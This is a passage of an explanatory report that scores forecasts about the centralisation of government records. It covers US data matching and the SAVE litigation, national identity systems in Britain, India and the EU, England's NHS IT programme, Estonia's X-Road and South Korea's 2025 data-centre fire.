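Studying advanced organisations made this a demanding test, because any merging should have appeared there first. But the survey covered the first decade or so of large-scale computing and relied on what organisations reported about themselves. Westin and Baker expected sharing to become easier and cheaper during the 1970s, and called for clear legal limits before that happened. They concluded that decisions about collecting and sharing records were "matters of policy choice, not technological determinism". They also saw a danger in the belief they had tested, because people who thought computers had already abolished privacy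 might "give up the fight".

### Linking files without a centre

By 1974 a Senate study had counted 858 federal databanks with more than 1.25 billion records on individuals. That year Congress and the budget office objected to FEDNET, a shared computer network that the government's purchasing agency was planning, and it too failed. Congress then passed the Privacy Act of 1974, which bars agencies from disclosing many personal records without the person's consent and makes them give public notice when they change how they use a system of records. *Senate Report No. 93-1183*, the committee report on the bill, argued that dividing the executive branch into separate agencies helped to keep it accountable, and that national databanks, whether "formal or de facto", would undermine this if they lacked legal safeguards.

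One exception in the Act lets agencies share records for a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the purpose for which they collected them, and officials came to read this generously. In 1977 the federal welfare department began comparing lists of welfare recipients with the government's payroll. In this practice, which officials called computer matching, two agencies compare their files, usually by social security number, to find people who appear in both, such as someone who draws both a salary and unemployment benefits. Each agency can keep its own file. Westin and Baker had warned that a common number would make linking easier and cheaper, and had asked Congress to reconsider its spread.

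Congress regulated the practice in the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. Agencies must sign a written agreement for each matching programme. Before cutting someone's benefit, they must check the result and notify that person. Congress added that nothing in the law authorised "a national data bank that combines, merges, or links information on individuals".

Sharing records between agencies produced some of the savings that Kaysen's committee had expected from a national data centre. For its 1982 economic and agricultural censuses, the Census Bureau took data on small businesses from other agencies' records instead of posting four million questionnaires, which saved nearly $70 million.

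Proposals to merge the statistical agencies themselves kept failing. The American Statistical Association's *Previous assessments of the federal statistical system* traces such ideas back to 1948, when a commission on government organisation wanted the Census Bureau to run the large repeated surveys. A working group under President George H.W. Bush considered merging four agencies and concluded that the savings would be minimal. Federal computing also spread out, from 432 computing centres in 1998 to 1,100 in 2009, before the budget office told agencies to consolidate them.

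Congress did create some central databases for particular purposes. In 1996, for example, it set up a national directory of newly hired workers, mainly to find parents who owed child support.

### The 2025 order and the courts

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It told agencies to give designated officials full access to unclassified records, as far as the law allowed, and to remove their own rules that hindered sharing and consolidating them. Like Kaysen's committee, the White House appealed to efficiency. But the committee had wanted records for research, while the order was meant to help officials find fraud and waste, which means looking at individual people.

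One of the resulting projects expanded the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements programme (SAVE), which Congress created in 1986 so that agencies could check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. A second order in March 2025, on elections, told the Social Security Administration to open its records to SAVE, which the Department of Homeland Security runs. The Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) describes how the programme now works. A state election office uploads a list of voters with identifying details, which can include social security numbers. SAVE sends these to the Social Security Administration, which searches its files and returns each person's full number and citizenship status to Homeland Security. The election office then receives either a confirmation or a request for more information. If SAVE cannot confirm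 that someone is a citizen, the office must ask that person for proof.

SAVE links two agencies' files without merging them, and one department runs the link. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that states had put tens of millions of voter records through the system by June 2026, and that it had wrongly flagged some citizens. The government is also compiling lists of adult citizens in each state, which is closer to the databank Gallagher feared.

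In June 2026 a federal judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, set the expanded programme aside, but on 25 September the Supreme Court let it run while the appeals continue. The majority thought the challengers would probably lose, because a 1996 immigration law forbids restrictions on sending citizenship information to Homeland Security "notwithstanding" other laws. That law probably overrides the Privacy Act in this case, but it would not do so for a project unrelated to citizenship or immigration.

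Other rulings in 2026 went both ways:

- The Justice Department had been collecting and distributing the personal information of millions of voters. Its policy was unlawful, according to Sooknanan (2026), in *Common Cause v. U.S. Department of Justice*, who struck it down on 9 October and on 2 November refused to suspend her ruling during the appeal.
- The government's personnel office broke the law by giving millions of employee records to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team. FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026) reports that the judge, Denise Cote, saw no credible explanation of why the team needed them. She has yet to decide the remedy.
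- A third judge refused to stop the health department from sharing aid recipients' information with Homeland Security and other agencies. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that the charities that sued had not shown irreparable harm.

These cases turned on the wording of statutes and on what the parties could prove. The cost of computing didn't decide any of them.

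### Scoring the claim

Hardly anyone in the 1960s gave a date by which computers would merge the government's files, so the scores below use three dates: the year of Westin and Baker's book, the last full year before the 2025 order, and 2026.

| Claim | Year | What had happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical centralisation: one databank holds the government's files | 1972 | Westin and Baker found no such consolidation | Failed |
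| Technical centralisation | 2024 | Agencies kept separate files and matched some of them | Failed |
| Technical centralisation | 2026 | Agencies linked more files and pooled some lists | Failed so far |
| Centralisation of control: one body decides how agencies use their files | 2024 | Agencies ran their own files under common privacy laws | Failed |
| Centralisation of control | 2026 | The White House ordered agencies to share, and courts blocked some projects | Held in part |
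| *Look*: agencies link files without a centre | 2024 | Matching was routine | Held |

Gallagher's warning shouldn't count as a failed forecast, because he described what might happen if the government built the centre, and he helped to stop the project.

The law was only one reason the files stayed separate. In the 1960s a full merger would have been too expensive, and Kaysen's committee had already complained of "jealousies and rivalries" between agencies. Later, matching records across files removed much of the reason to merge them. But other governments have used similar computers to build national identity registers, so the technology alone didn't keep American records separate.

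The claim about control was partly right in 2026 because of an order that a later president could withdraw. Computing had been getting cheaper for decades before 2025 without giving the White House this role, but cheaper computing did make the change of policy much faster to carry out. In 1966 most federal records were still on paper, and a president who wanted to link them would have had to wait years while clerks typed them in. In 2025 Homeland Security launched the expanded SAVE two months after the order on elections.

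## National identity systems in Britain, India and the European Union

By the early 2000s a government could buy fingerprint scanners, smart cards and databases large enough to register every resident, and many officials expected each country to end up with one official identity system. Britain, India and the European Union (EU) had access to much the same equipment but took different approaches. Britain passed a law for a central register and destroyed the register within five years. India put the fingerprints of more than a billion people in one database. The EU has told its 27 member states to offer an app that can prove a person's age without consulting any database.

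### What a central register is needed for

An identity system has to establish who someone is when they join, check later that the same person is using the identity, and let them prove facts such as their age. A government may also want to link its departments' records on that person. The National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (2026) treats linking as a separate problem. Someone who has proved that he is John Smith may still be "Smith J." in one department's files and "John H. Smith" in another's, with a different reference number in each.

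The technical case for a central register is strongest at enrolment. To stop one person joining twice under different names, a computer has to compare each new set of fingerprints with every set already enrolled, so it needs access to all of them. Enrolling n people takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons, or about 720 million billion for a population of 1.2 billion. Countries with reliable birth registration can avoid most of this work by giving each child a number at birth.

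Identity checks after enrolment don't need a central register, because a chip in a card or phone can store the holder's fingerprint and compare it with the finger on the sensor. A government that uses a central register to enrol people can therefore choose whether to consult it each time they prove who they are.

### Britain's identity cards

The Identity Cards Act 2006 provided for a National Identity Register of names, addresses and biometric data, with a log of the organisations that checked each entry. Tony Blair, then prime minister, wrote in the *Daily Telegraph* in November 2006 that the case for the cards was "a case not about liberty but about the modern world". Ministers also argued that most of the spending was unavoidable because about 70% of the cost of the combined card and passport scheme would go on passports with biometric chips, which other countries were starting to require.

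In 2005 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, estimated that passports and identity cards would cost £584 million a year, or £5.84 billion over ten years. *The Identity Project*, published that June by a team at the London School of Economics (LSE), estimated £10.6 billion to £19.2 billion for the same period, with a middle figure of £14.5 billion. Divided among about 49 million people aged 16 and over, the Home Office figure comes to about £120 each and the LSE's middle figure to about £300.

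The two cost estimates differed largely because the LSE team expected the government to renew cards and fingerprints more often, while the Home Office left out what other departments would spend on using the cards. The team also said that international standards required only a digital photograph in the passport, not fingerprints or a register. The government rejected the LSE's figures, and the scheme ended before anyone could find out which estimate was closer.

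In December 2006 the Home Office gave up its plan to hold the identity register in one new database and decided to spread the data across three existing government systems. That reduced technical centralisation, but the Home Office would still have controlled the register.

In 2009 Labour decided that identity cards would not be compulsory for British citizens. The Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats had both promised to abolish the scheme, and the coalition they formed after the May 2010 election passed a law to do so that year. The coalition said it wanted "to reverse the erosion of civil liberties". The scheme had issued fewer than 15,000 cards, according to the National Audit Office. Officials destroyed the register in February 2011.

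Ministers were right about passports with chips, which other countries' rules made hard to avoid. Britain has issued them since 2006, and this part of the plan went ahead without the register. The chip stores the details on the photo page and a digital image of the face. At the 2021 census, 45.7 million residents held a British passport.

### Verify and One Login

The coalition still needed a way for people to identify themselves online, and it chose a federated system called GOV.UK Verify. A user picked an approved company, such as the Post Office or Experian, which checked their identity and sent the result through a government hub to the department concerned. The hub kept the company from learning which service the person was using, and the department from learning which company had checked their identity. The department then had to match the person to its own records.

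Verify was meant to have 25 million users by 2020. In 2019 the government's auditors found that it had 3.6 million, and that 48% of those who tried could verify their identity online, against a forecast of 90%. According to UK Parliament's *Digital ID*, a committee of MPs concluded the same year that Verify had missed all of its original performance targets. When it closed in 2023, it had almost 10 million accounts and 27 online services used it.

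The federated design doesn't explain all of this. The programme had dropped support for businesses and for people acting on someone else's behalf, so an accountant couldn't use Verify to manage a client's tax. The tax authority kept its older system, Government Gateway, which had more than 56 million active accounts in the year to March 2025. Verify also left each department to match people to the department's records, a problem that a centrally run system would have faced too.

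The replacement, GOV.UK One Login, is a single account that the government runs itself, and it is Britain's most centralised design since the identity card. By January 2026 more than 13 million people had used it to reach over 120 services. But it is one of several systems. NHS Login, the health service's equivalent, had more than 45 million registered users by June and isn't linked to One Login. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own sign-ins.

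### The digital ID of 2025

In September 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a national digital ID and said that by 2029 people would need it to prove their right to work. The government presented it mainly as a way to stop illegal working. Dunlop and Rutter, in *Andy Burnham’s ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, found the plan weak from the start because nobody had explained why employers who ignored paper checks would be more diligent about digital ones, and the government's spending review had set aside no money for it.

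The scheme would have been less centralised than the 2006 one because each department would have kept its own data. The government would have issued one credential to everybody and linked the records behind it.

The British government made the ID voluntary in January 2026, after protests that included a parliamentary petition with nearly 3 million signatures. It opened a consultation in March, and Parallel Parliament's *Digital ID* (2026) records the minister's promise that people who didn't want to use the ID would still have the traditional routes. In June the Cabinet Office announced in *Business and civil society leaders brought together to help build digital ID* (2026) that senior figures would help to deliver it.

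Starmer resigned the following month, and his successor, Andy Burnham, cancelled the scheme. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the time and resources would go to problems such as the cost of living. The scheme was estimated to cost £1.8 billion over three years, but most of that money had never been allocated, so Dunlop and Rutter thought there were no savings to redirect.

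Burnham had been a junior minister for identity cards in the 2000s. In September 2025, as mayor of Greater Manchester, he warned that the new plan could "consume a huge amount of time" and still come to nothing. Ten months later he had the power to make that forecast come true, much as Vail had with his forecast of a telephone monopoly.

### What Britain has now

Employers must still check that new staff have the right to work, and can do so digitally through private companies. At the end of June 2026 an official register listed 47 companies that met the government's standards and offered 64 certified services. Biometric Update's *OfDIA confirms commitment to DVS trust framework in annual report* reports that the whole digital identity industry has 275 firms and about £2 billion in annual revenue, but is growing slowly. In September, *UK Trust Mark awarded to first five DVS providers* (McConvey,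 2026) named the first companies allowed to display the official trust mark. Pubs and shops in England and Wales can now accept digital proof of age.

Britain has many private identity providers, but Burt (2026), in *UK guidance indicates only gov’t digital ID wallet will get primary credentials*, reports that they will have access only to derived credentials, which are made from the official digital document. The government's wallet app will hold the originals. If that remains the policy, the government will control the evidence that competing private companies use to check identities.

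Civil-liberties groups remain concerned about digital ID despite the cancellation. Big Brother Watch (2026) wants a legal right to use physical documents, so that digital ID doesn't become compulsory in practice as more businesses expect it. Liberty argues in *Digital ID* (2026) that many of the scheme's aims continue in other programmes, such as the online visas that have replaced immigration documents.

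Britain and the EU do not appear to have agreed to recognise each other's digital identities. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the joint statement from their May 2025 summit did not explicitly mention digital policy. Certification bodies on the two sides made a deal in 2024 to help British firms enter the EU market, but Biometric Update's *Conformity assessment deal links UK, EU firms* reports that neither framework automatically recognises the other.

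### How Aadhaar works

India had patchy birth registration and many separate forms of identification, including ration cards, voter cards and tax numbers. In 2009 the government set up the Unique Identification Authority of India to give every resident a 12-digit number, called Aadhaar. In its 2010 strategy, the authority said the number would become the single source of identity verification.

To enrol someone, an operator records their name, date of birth, gender and address, and takes a photograph, ten fingerprints and scans of both irises. The authority's computers compare the biometric data with those of everyone already enrolled. If they find no match, the authority issues the person a random number.

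Identity checks also go through the authority's central database. A person collecting subsidised food gives their number and puts a finger on a reader, which sends the encrypted print to the database. The system compares it with that person's record and returns a yes or no. The person can sometimes use a code sent to their phone instead of a fingerprint. Banks can receive the customer's name, address and photograph as well as the result.

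With this arrangement, shops don't have to store fingerprints, but it needs a working connection and a readable fingerprint. In 2018 the authority told the Supreme Court that about 12% of authentication attempts for government services failed, though some people succeeded on a later try. The National Audit Office notes that India tightened the system after earlier data breaches, and that people can now give out a temporary token instead of their permanent number.

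India's identity authority has issued more than 1.4 billion numbers. It handled about 27 billion authentications in the year to March 2025, or 74 million a day. By early 2018 it had spent about 90 billion rupees, or 75 rupees (less than £1) for each person enrolled. The Home Office's £120 isn't directly comparable, because it covered ten years of issuing passports and cards, but the difference is too large for the technology to have determined the price. India saved money by issuing a number instead of a smart card and by paying contractors for each successful enrolment.

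### The disputed savings

The Indian government says it has saved a total of 3.48 trillion rupees, about £30 billion, by paying benefits directly into bank accounts. The payment system relies heavily on Aadhaar to remove duplicate and fictitious recipients. Critics dispute how much of any saving is due to the identity system.

A 2016 World Bank report said India's identity system could save $11 billion a year. The economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera traced that figure to its source and found that it was the total value of the payments, not the amount saved. The same year, India's national auditor examined cooking-gas subsidies, one of the government's main examples of savings. Spending on them had fallen by about 233 billion rupees, and lower gas prices accounted for 92% of the drop.

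The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar ran the best test, a randomised experiment in the state of Jharkhand that covered 15 million recipients of subsidised food. Some areas began to require Aadhaar authentication before others. The requirement alone did not reduce the amount of food that went missing, and it cut benefits by 10% for people who had not previously registered an ID. When the state later used the authentication records to decide how much grain to send to shops, much less went missing, but people who were entitled to food also received less.

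An earlier experiment by the same economists had a better result. In Andhra Pradesh, biometric smart cards made welfare payments faster and reduced theft without shutting people out. The cards were part of a state programme that predated the widespread use of Aadhaar, so these gains didn't require a single national database.

### What the Supreme Court allowed

In September 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar by four votes to one. The government could require it for welfare benefits and tax returns, but not for bank accounts, mobile phone contracts or school admission. The judges also struck down the provision that let private companies demand it by contract, and cut the time the authority could keep authentication records from five years to six months.

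India's Supreme Court limited the purposes for which the government could require Aadhaar, but left the database in place. In 2019 Parliament let banks and phone companies accept Aadhaar from customers who offered it voluntarily, and new rules in 2025 let more private services use it. Indians still need a separate passport to travel abroad and a licence to drive.

### The European wallet

The EU's earlier rules let people use one country's electronic identity in another, but Kennedys' *The European Digital Identity Framework* explains that the technical layer connecting the national systems was prone to problems and built mainly for public services. In September 2020 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a secure European identity that people could use anywhere in the EU instead of logging in through a big platform. A revised law now requires every member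 state to offer at least one digital identity wallet, a phone app that stores official documents and works across the EU.

Von der Leyen promised a common system but did not call for a single operator. Manaila and Tullis explain that a government can build its wallet, commission a company to do so, or recognise one a company has built independently. Using a wallet is voluntary. Public services that require electronic identification must accept wallets from the end of 2026, and some private services, such as banks, must do so from a year later.

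A wallet can prove that someone is over 18 without revealing their name or contacting a register. In one of the formats the EU has chosen, it works roughly like this:

1. The issuer, such as a national registry, lists separate facts about the person, including their name, their date of birth and whether they are over 18.
2. It combines each fact with its own random number and turns the result into a hash, a short string of characters that is practically impossible to work backwards from.
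3. It adds a digital signature to the list of hashes and sends everything to the person's phone.
4. In a shop, the phone sends the signed list together with the "over 18" fact and its random number.
5. The shop's device recalculates that hash, finds it in the list and checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which comes from a published list of trusted issuers.

The shop can't read the other facts because it has only their hashes. Without the random numbers, it could guess them by hashing every possible value. A century contains about 36,500 dates, so a computer could find a matching date of birth almost at once. The phone also signs a fresh message with a secret key stored in its hardware, which prevents a thief from using a copied credential on another phone.

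If the wallet shows the same signed list every time, two shops that compare records can tell they served the same customer. The wallet can reduce this risk by storing many versions of a credential and using each one once. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups think the safeguards aren't ready and the wallet could make people easier to track. Each country also still needs reliable records from which to issue the credentials.

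EU member states have until 24 December 2026 to provide a digital identity wallet. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three had done so and that the other 24 would miss the deadline. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), a tracker updated on 26 October, counted three wallets in production across the 37 European jurisdictions it covers. It listed Denmark's app as live but noted that the app still lacks some required functions. Germany plans to launch its wallet on 2 January 2027, nine days late.

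Even three may be too many. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quotes a Latvian official who said on 2 December that practically no country would meet the deadline, because the Commission was still working on the rules for certifying wallets. Estonia, which has one of the most advanced digital governments, opened its tender only in May 2026. The Information System Authority's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* says that signing a contract could take about a year.

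A common specification has allowed different systems to work together, though with some loss of speed. Digital Policy Alert's *European Union and India concluded negotiations for a Free Trade Agreement* (2026) notes that the deal includes making the two sides' digital identity frameworks compatible. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India, EU Test Digital Identity Interoperability as Twin Transition Gains Shape* describes early work on connecting Aadhaar with the European wallet. If this work succeeds, India's centralised system and the EU's federated one will be able to exchange proofs of identity without either replacing the other.

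### Microsoft Passport

Companies have also tried to provide a single identity. Microsoft introduced Passport in 1999 so that people could sign in to many websites with one account. In March 2001 it announced HailStorm, a set of online services that would store a user's calendar, contacts and payment details and use Passport for sign-in. Windows XP, released that October, prompted users to create a Passport account. Privacy groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, that Microsoft was using its control of Windows to push people into Passport. Many in the industry expected Passport to become the web's standard sign-in.

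Microsoft's Passport had plenty of users, mainly because everyone with a Hotmail address had an account. But other companies didn't want Microsoft between them and their customers. Sun Microsystems and others founded the Liberty Alliance in 2001 to write open standards for sharing sign-ins. In 2002 Microsoft shelved HailStorm and settled the US Federal Trade Commission's charges that it had misrepresented Passport's security. The jobs site Monster dropped Passport in 2004, and eBay followed in early 2005.

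Kim Cameron, Microsoft's identity architect, argued in *The Laws of Identity* (2005) that Passport worked well for signing in to Microsoft's services but failed for everyone else's. People could see why Microsoft should be involved in their Hotmail account, but not in a purchase from another company.

Signing in to one site with an account from another became common anyway. Many websites now have sign-in buttons for Google, Apple and Facebook, and Microsoft remains a large provider for workplaces. These services use open standards, so a site can support several of them and still let people create an ordinary account. Apple helped to keep the choice open by requiring, from 2019, that most apps offering a rival's sign-in offer Apple's as well. It has since relaxed the rule to allow similar privacy-protecting alternatives.

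### Scoring the claims

The table also includes two forecasts of how widely people would use a system. In its 2008 plan, the Home Office expected nearly everyone to have an identity card by 2017. In January 2017 Amitabh Kant, who ran the Indian government's policy institute, predicted that payment by thumbprint would make bank cards and cash machines irrelevant by 2020.

| Claim | Deadline | What had happened | Score |
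|---|---|---|---|
| British ministers: biometric passports are unavoidable | None; scored for 2026 | Britain issues them, without a central identity register | Held |
| Home Office: nearly everyone has an identity card | 2017 | A new government abolished the cards in 2010 | Failed |
| Verify: 25 million users | 2020 | It had under 10 million when it closed in 2023 | Failed |
| Starmer: workers need the national digital ID | 2029 | His successor cancelled it | Failing so far |
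| Indian authority: Aadhaar is the single source of identity verification | None; scored for 2026 | Nearly all adults have a number, but other documents remain in use | Held in part |
| Kant: thumbprints replace bank cards and cash machines | 2020 | Indians still had hundreds of millions of bank cards | Failed |
| EU: every member state offers a wallet | 24 December 2026 | Three did, at most | Failing so far |
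| Industry: Passport is the web's standard sign-in | None; scored for 2006 | Major sites had dropped it | Failed |

The EU's countdown lasted two years, so the usual 30% margin ends around the end of July 2027. Latvia expects to launch within that margin, but Estonia may only just have signed its contract by then.

Aadhaar comes closest to supporting the claim that one system would prevail. Part of its success is due to the law, which requires people to have a number to claim many benefits and file tax returns. But more than 600 million people had enrolled by mid-2014, before most of those requirements existed, although many probably expected to need a number later.

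Elections affected the identity schemes in both Britain and India, but at different stages of their rollout. Narendra Modi criticised Aadhaar during the 2014 campaign, then expanded it as prime minister. By then hundreds of millions of people had numbers and agencies were building services around them, an example of the technological momentum that Dafoe describes. The British coalition only had to cancel a few thousand cards. If the 2010 election had come five years later, abolition would have cost much more, and the parties might have been less willing to promise it.

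Existing registers help explain why identity systems have spread with less argument elsewhere. The National Audit Office finds that in countries without a history of mandatory identity systems, success depends on people finding a digital identity useful. But a register doesn't determine who runs the system. Singapore's government issues one digital identity for public and private services. In Norway the banks jointly run BankID, which has become the national digital identity in practice, so a single system emerged without the state operating it.

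## Government computing in England, Estonia and South Korea

Ministers and officials have often said that merging departments' computer systems would make public services cheaper and better, because one large system should cost less than many small ones and staff everywhere should be able to see the same records. England tried to buy a common set of medical records systems for its whole health service, and South Korea moved its ministries' machines into shared data centres. Estonia, by contrast, connected its agencies' systems without merging them.

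### England's National Programme for IT

In 2002 Tony Blair's government started the National Programme for IT to give the National Health Service (NHS) in England common computer systems. Until then, hospitals had bought their own, and few could send a patient's record to one another. Philip Dunne, a Conservative MP who criticised the programme, describes central purchasing as a way to increase the use of IT and "to secure economies of scale". He puts the expected cost at £12.4 billion over the ten years to 2013–14.

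The plan included two records for every patient. The detailed record would hold the full medical history, for use by the patient's GP and local hospitals. The summary record would hold key facts such as allergies, for staff treating the patient anywhere in England. The National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011) explains that the Department of Health awarded four suppliers five ten-year contracts for the detailed records in 2003–04, worth about £5 billion in total. Each supplier covered one or two regions. Almost all NHS trusts (the bodies that run hospitals) and GP practices were due to have a system by the end of 2007, with all functions working by 2010.

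The number of suppliers soon fell. Accenture gave up its two regions in 2006, and Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) took them over. The department ended Fujitsu's contract for the South in 2008. That left only BT and CSC, and CSC now had three of the five regions.

CSC's original contracts covered a records system called Lorenzo and were worth £3.1 billion, according to UK Parliament's *Dismantled National Programme for IT in NHS* (2013). CSC planned to install Lorenzo at 220 trusts, but The Independent reported that by 2013 the department expected only 22 to take it.

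Other parts of the programme worked. Hospitals replaced X-ray film with digital images, and the NHS gained a broadband network, a national email service and a central index of patients. Most of these either connected organisations or did a job that varies little from one hospital to the next.

In September 2011 the government announced that it would dismantle the programme. The Independent reported that trusts could instead buy or develop whatever systems suited them, and that a much smaller central server would query those systems when staff elsewhere needed information.

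### Why the NHS programme failed

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported several times on the National Programme for IT in the NHS. UK Parliament's *IT in the NHS report* (2009) found that essential systems were late or disappointed the clinicians who used them, that many staff remained unenthusiastic, and that taxpayers might have to pay the suppliers even if trusts turned the systems down. In UK Parliament's *MPs report on the National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011), the committee's chair, Margaret Hodge, said that a "one-size-fits-all system in the NHS was a massive risk" and had proved unworkable. The department agreed that "the original vision was flawed", in a statement quoted by Collins in *Summary of today's National Audit Office report on £11.4bn NHS IT scheme*.

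The committee found that the department was paying BT £9 million to install a system at each site, when NHS organisations outside the programme had bought the same systems for under £2 million. The two prices may not have covered exactly the same work, but under the scale argument, central purchasing should have lowered the price.

Part of the explanation is that only some of the cost of a records system is fixed. A company writes the software once, but it must move old records, train staff and adapt the system at every hospital. If development cost £200 million and each installation £5 million, the average cost per trust would be £5.9 million across 220 trusts but £14.1 million across 22. The expected saving therefore depends on a forecast of how many trusts will want the system, and trusts that already had one they liked had little reason to switch. The department had also lost bargaining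 power, because it could hardly drop either of its two remaining suppliers.

The department spent less than it had planned, largely because it delivered much less. Silicon UK's *Taxpayer To Continue Bankrolling "Dismantled" NHS IT Project* compares a likely cost of more than £9.8 billion with benefits of £3.7 billion. This is a little unfair, since the benefits run only to March 2012 and the costs continue afterwards. The National Audit Office's *Review of the final benefits statement* puts £2.5 billion of the costs after that date, so the programme had cost about £7.3 billion for its £3.7 billion of benefits. The department expected the benefits to overtake the costs eventually, but the auditors doubted it because many of those benefits depended on installing a set number of systems by a set time, which the programme had failed to do for ten years. The £9.8 billion also left out Lorenzo's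 future costs and the dispute with Fujitsu.

### How a request crosses the X-Road

Estonia has run a data exchange called the X-Road since 2001. e-Estonia's *X-road*, the government's own account, describes a platform that connects hundreds of public and private databases while each authority keeps running its own systems. Estonian law forbids agencies to set up a second database for the same data, so other agencies have to get people's addresses from the population register.

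Nortal, an Estonian software company, uses an address lookup as its example. In outline, it works like this:

1. An official's case system sends a request to the agency's security server, a gateway between the agency and the X-Road.
2. The security server checks its copy of the X-Road's membership list to confirm that the population register belongs and that its certificates are valid.
3. The security server signs the request with the agency's digital key and sends it over the public Internet through an encrypted channel.
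4. The register's own security server verifies the signature, checks that the agency has permission to ask for addresses, and passes the request to the register.
5. The register finds the address, and its security server signs the reply and sends it straight back.
6. Both security servers log the exchange, and from time to time they add a trusted timestamp to their logs.

The address never passes through a central computer. X-Road's *Security Server Architecture* explains that the logs let either side prove to a third party that it received a particular request or reply. They also make snooping riskier, because an official who looks up a neighbour leaves a signed record in two places. Signing and logging cannot stop an official with permission to see an address from misusing it.

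Estonia had several reasons to build the system this way. By the late 1990s its agencies already had databases that ran on different software, and the small, newly independent country could not easily afford to replace them all. In the mid-1990s, a businessman had also caused a scandal by combining several official databases and offering copies for sale. A single national database would have made that easier. *X-Road Fact Sheet* (2020) compares the design to peer-to-peer file sharing, in which participants connect to each other directly.

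### The central parts of the X-Road

X-Road is federated, but parts of it are central. The state decides who may join and which technical rules they follow. A central server publishes the list of members, and an approved authority issues the certificates that prove who they are. With the usual settings, the security servers can work without the central server for only 9 minutes, according to *Resisting Failure* by NIIS, the Nordic institute that maintains the software. After that, their copies of the list expire and messages stop until the central server returns.

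Estonia also centralises people's credentials. Every resident has a personal code that all the registers use, so Estonian agencies avoid the record-matching that British departments have to do. Most adults sign in with a state identity card or a phone-based equivalent. In 2017 researchers found a security flaw in the chips of about 750,000 cards, and the government suspended the certificates on all of them until their holders installed an update. Although the databases were separate, a flaw in the shared cards could still disrupt access to all of them at once.

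### The savings claimed for the X-Road

The most concrete figure is for police vehicle checks. According to a description of the X-Road on Interoperable Europe, a European Commission site, a check used to take three officers 20 minutes and now takes one officer two seconds. The description gives no source for the earlier time and doesn't show how often officers made such checks.

Estonian officials also quote large totals of working time saved each year. They multiply the number of requests by an assumed saving for each, so the total depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose the X-Road carries a billion requests a year. If 5% of them replace a task that would have taken a person 15 minutes, the saving is 12.5 million hours. If 1% replace a five-minute task, it is about 830,000 hours, one-fifteenth as much. Most requests come from computers and would never have happened if a clerk had to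 make them.

These figures compare the X-Road with paper and telephone calls. They are evidence that agencies can give each other fast access to records without merging them. They don't show that Estonia's design is cheaper than a central one, because a single merged database could also check a car in two seconds.

### South Korea's shared data centres

Until 2005, South Korean ministries ran their computers in their own buildings. That year the government opened a national data centre in Daejeon and began moving the ministries' machines into it. Others followed in Gwangju and Daegu. The agency that runs them is now called the National Information Resources Service (NIRS).

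South Korea centralised the technology but only part of the control over it. NIRS ran the buildings and machines, while each ministry ran its own software. The presidential committee on AI strategy (국가인공지능전략위원회) concluded in its plan for rebuilding the system, *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), that nobody had overall responsibility for managing the risks. One tenant agency told the committee that it had asked in March 2024 for a standby copy of one of its most important systems. NIRS refused the next month because it hadn't yet settled its policy.

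State auditors had also warned about the machines, which they examined after an outage in November 2023 shut down government services. Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* reports that the auditors found that failures rose sharply once machines were four to seven years old, but that NIRS had set replacement ages of six to nine years.

### The Daejeon fire

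On the evening of 26 September 2025, contractors at Daejeon were moving lithium-ion backup batteries from a fifth-floor server room to the basement. NIRS wanted to separate them from the servers because of a fire at a commercial data centre in 2022. Sparks set a battery alight, and the fire destroyed the room.

South Korea's state auditors called the NIRS fire a man-made disaster, according to a Korean newspaper report (김, 2026, *감사원 "국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공"*). They found that contractors had illegally passed the work to two unregistered firms, whose workers cut the power to only one of eight battery racks. NIRS asked firefighters to avoid using water because it feared for the network, so they didn't start spraying until about three hours after the fire began. In 2024 NIRS had also turned away fire inspectors, saying the server rooms were a secure area.

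The fire burned one room, but NIRS shut down the whole centre overnight, stopping all 709 government systems there. Officials at first counted 647 systems and corrected the figure almost two weeks later, according to Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. By then they had restored 27% of the systems. They had restored 693 by 14 November and moved the last 16 to Daegu by 30 December, 95 days after the fire.

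Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* reports that the fire, which came just before the Chuseok holiday, disrupted services including postal deliveries, the main public services website, mobile identity cards, government procurement and cremation bookings.

Some data were permanently lost. Officials had stored working documents on a service called G-Drive, which NIRS didn't back up because its files were large and had no standard structure. *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* (Jennings-Trace, 2025) put the loss at more than 850 terabytes. The fire service also lost a large collection of data. Another 237 systems kept their original data and backups in the same server room. Only 54 of the 709 systems had a disaster-recovery system, and staff managed to use just seven of those.

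The auditors estimated the damage at 351 billion won, about $260 million. Buildings and equipment accounted for 102 billion of that, and the rest came from lost data, officials' lost time and the cost to the public of services they couldn't use.

### Changes by late 2026

The government has since regraded about 15,000 public systems by the harm that an outage would do. 한 (2026), in *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다*, gives the new limits on recovery time:

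| Grade | Example | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| A1, national core | Resident registration | Within 1 hour |
| A2, essential to the public | Epidemic control | 3 to 12 hours |
| A3, important to administration | Budget accounting | 1 to 5 days |
| A4, general | An agency's website | Within 3 weeks |

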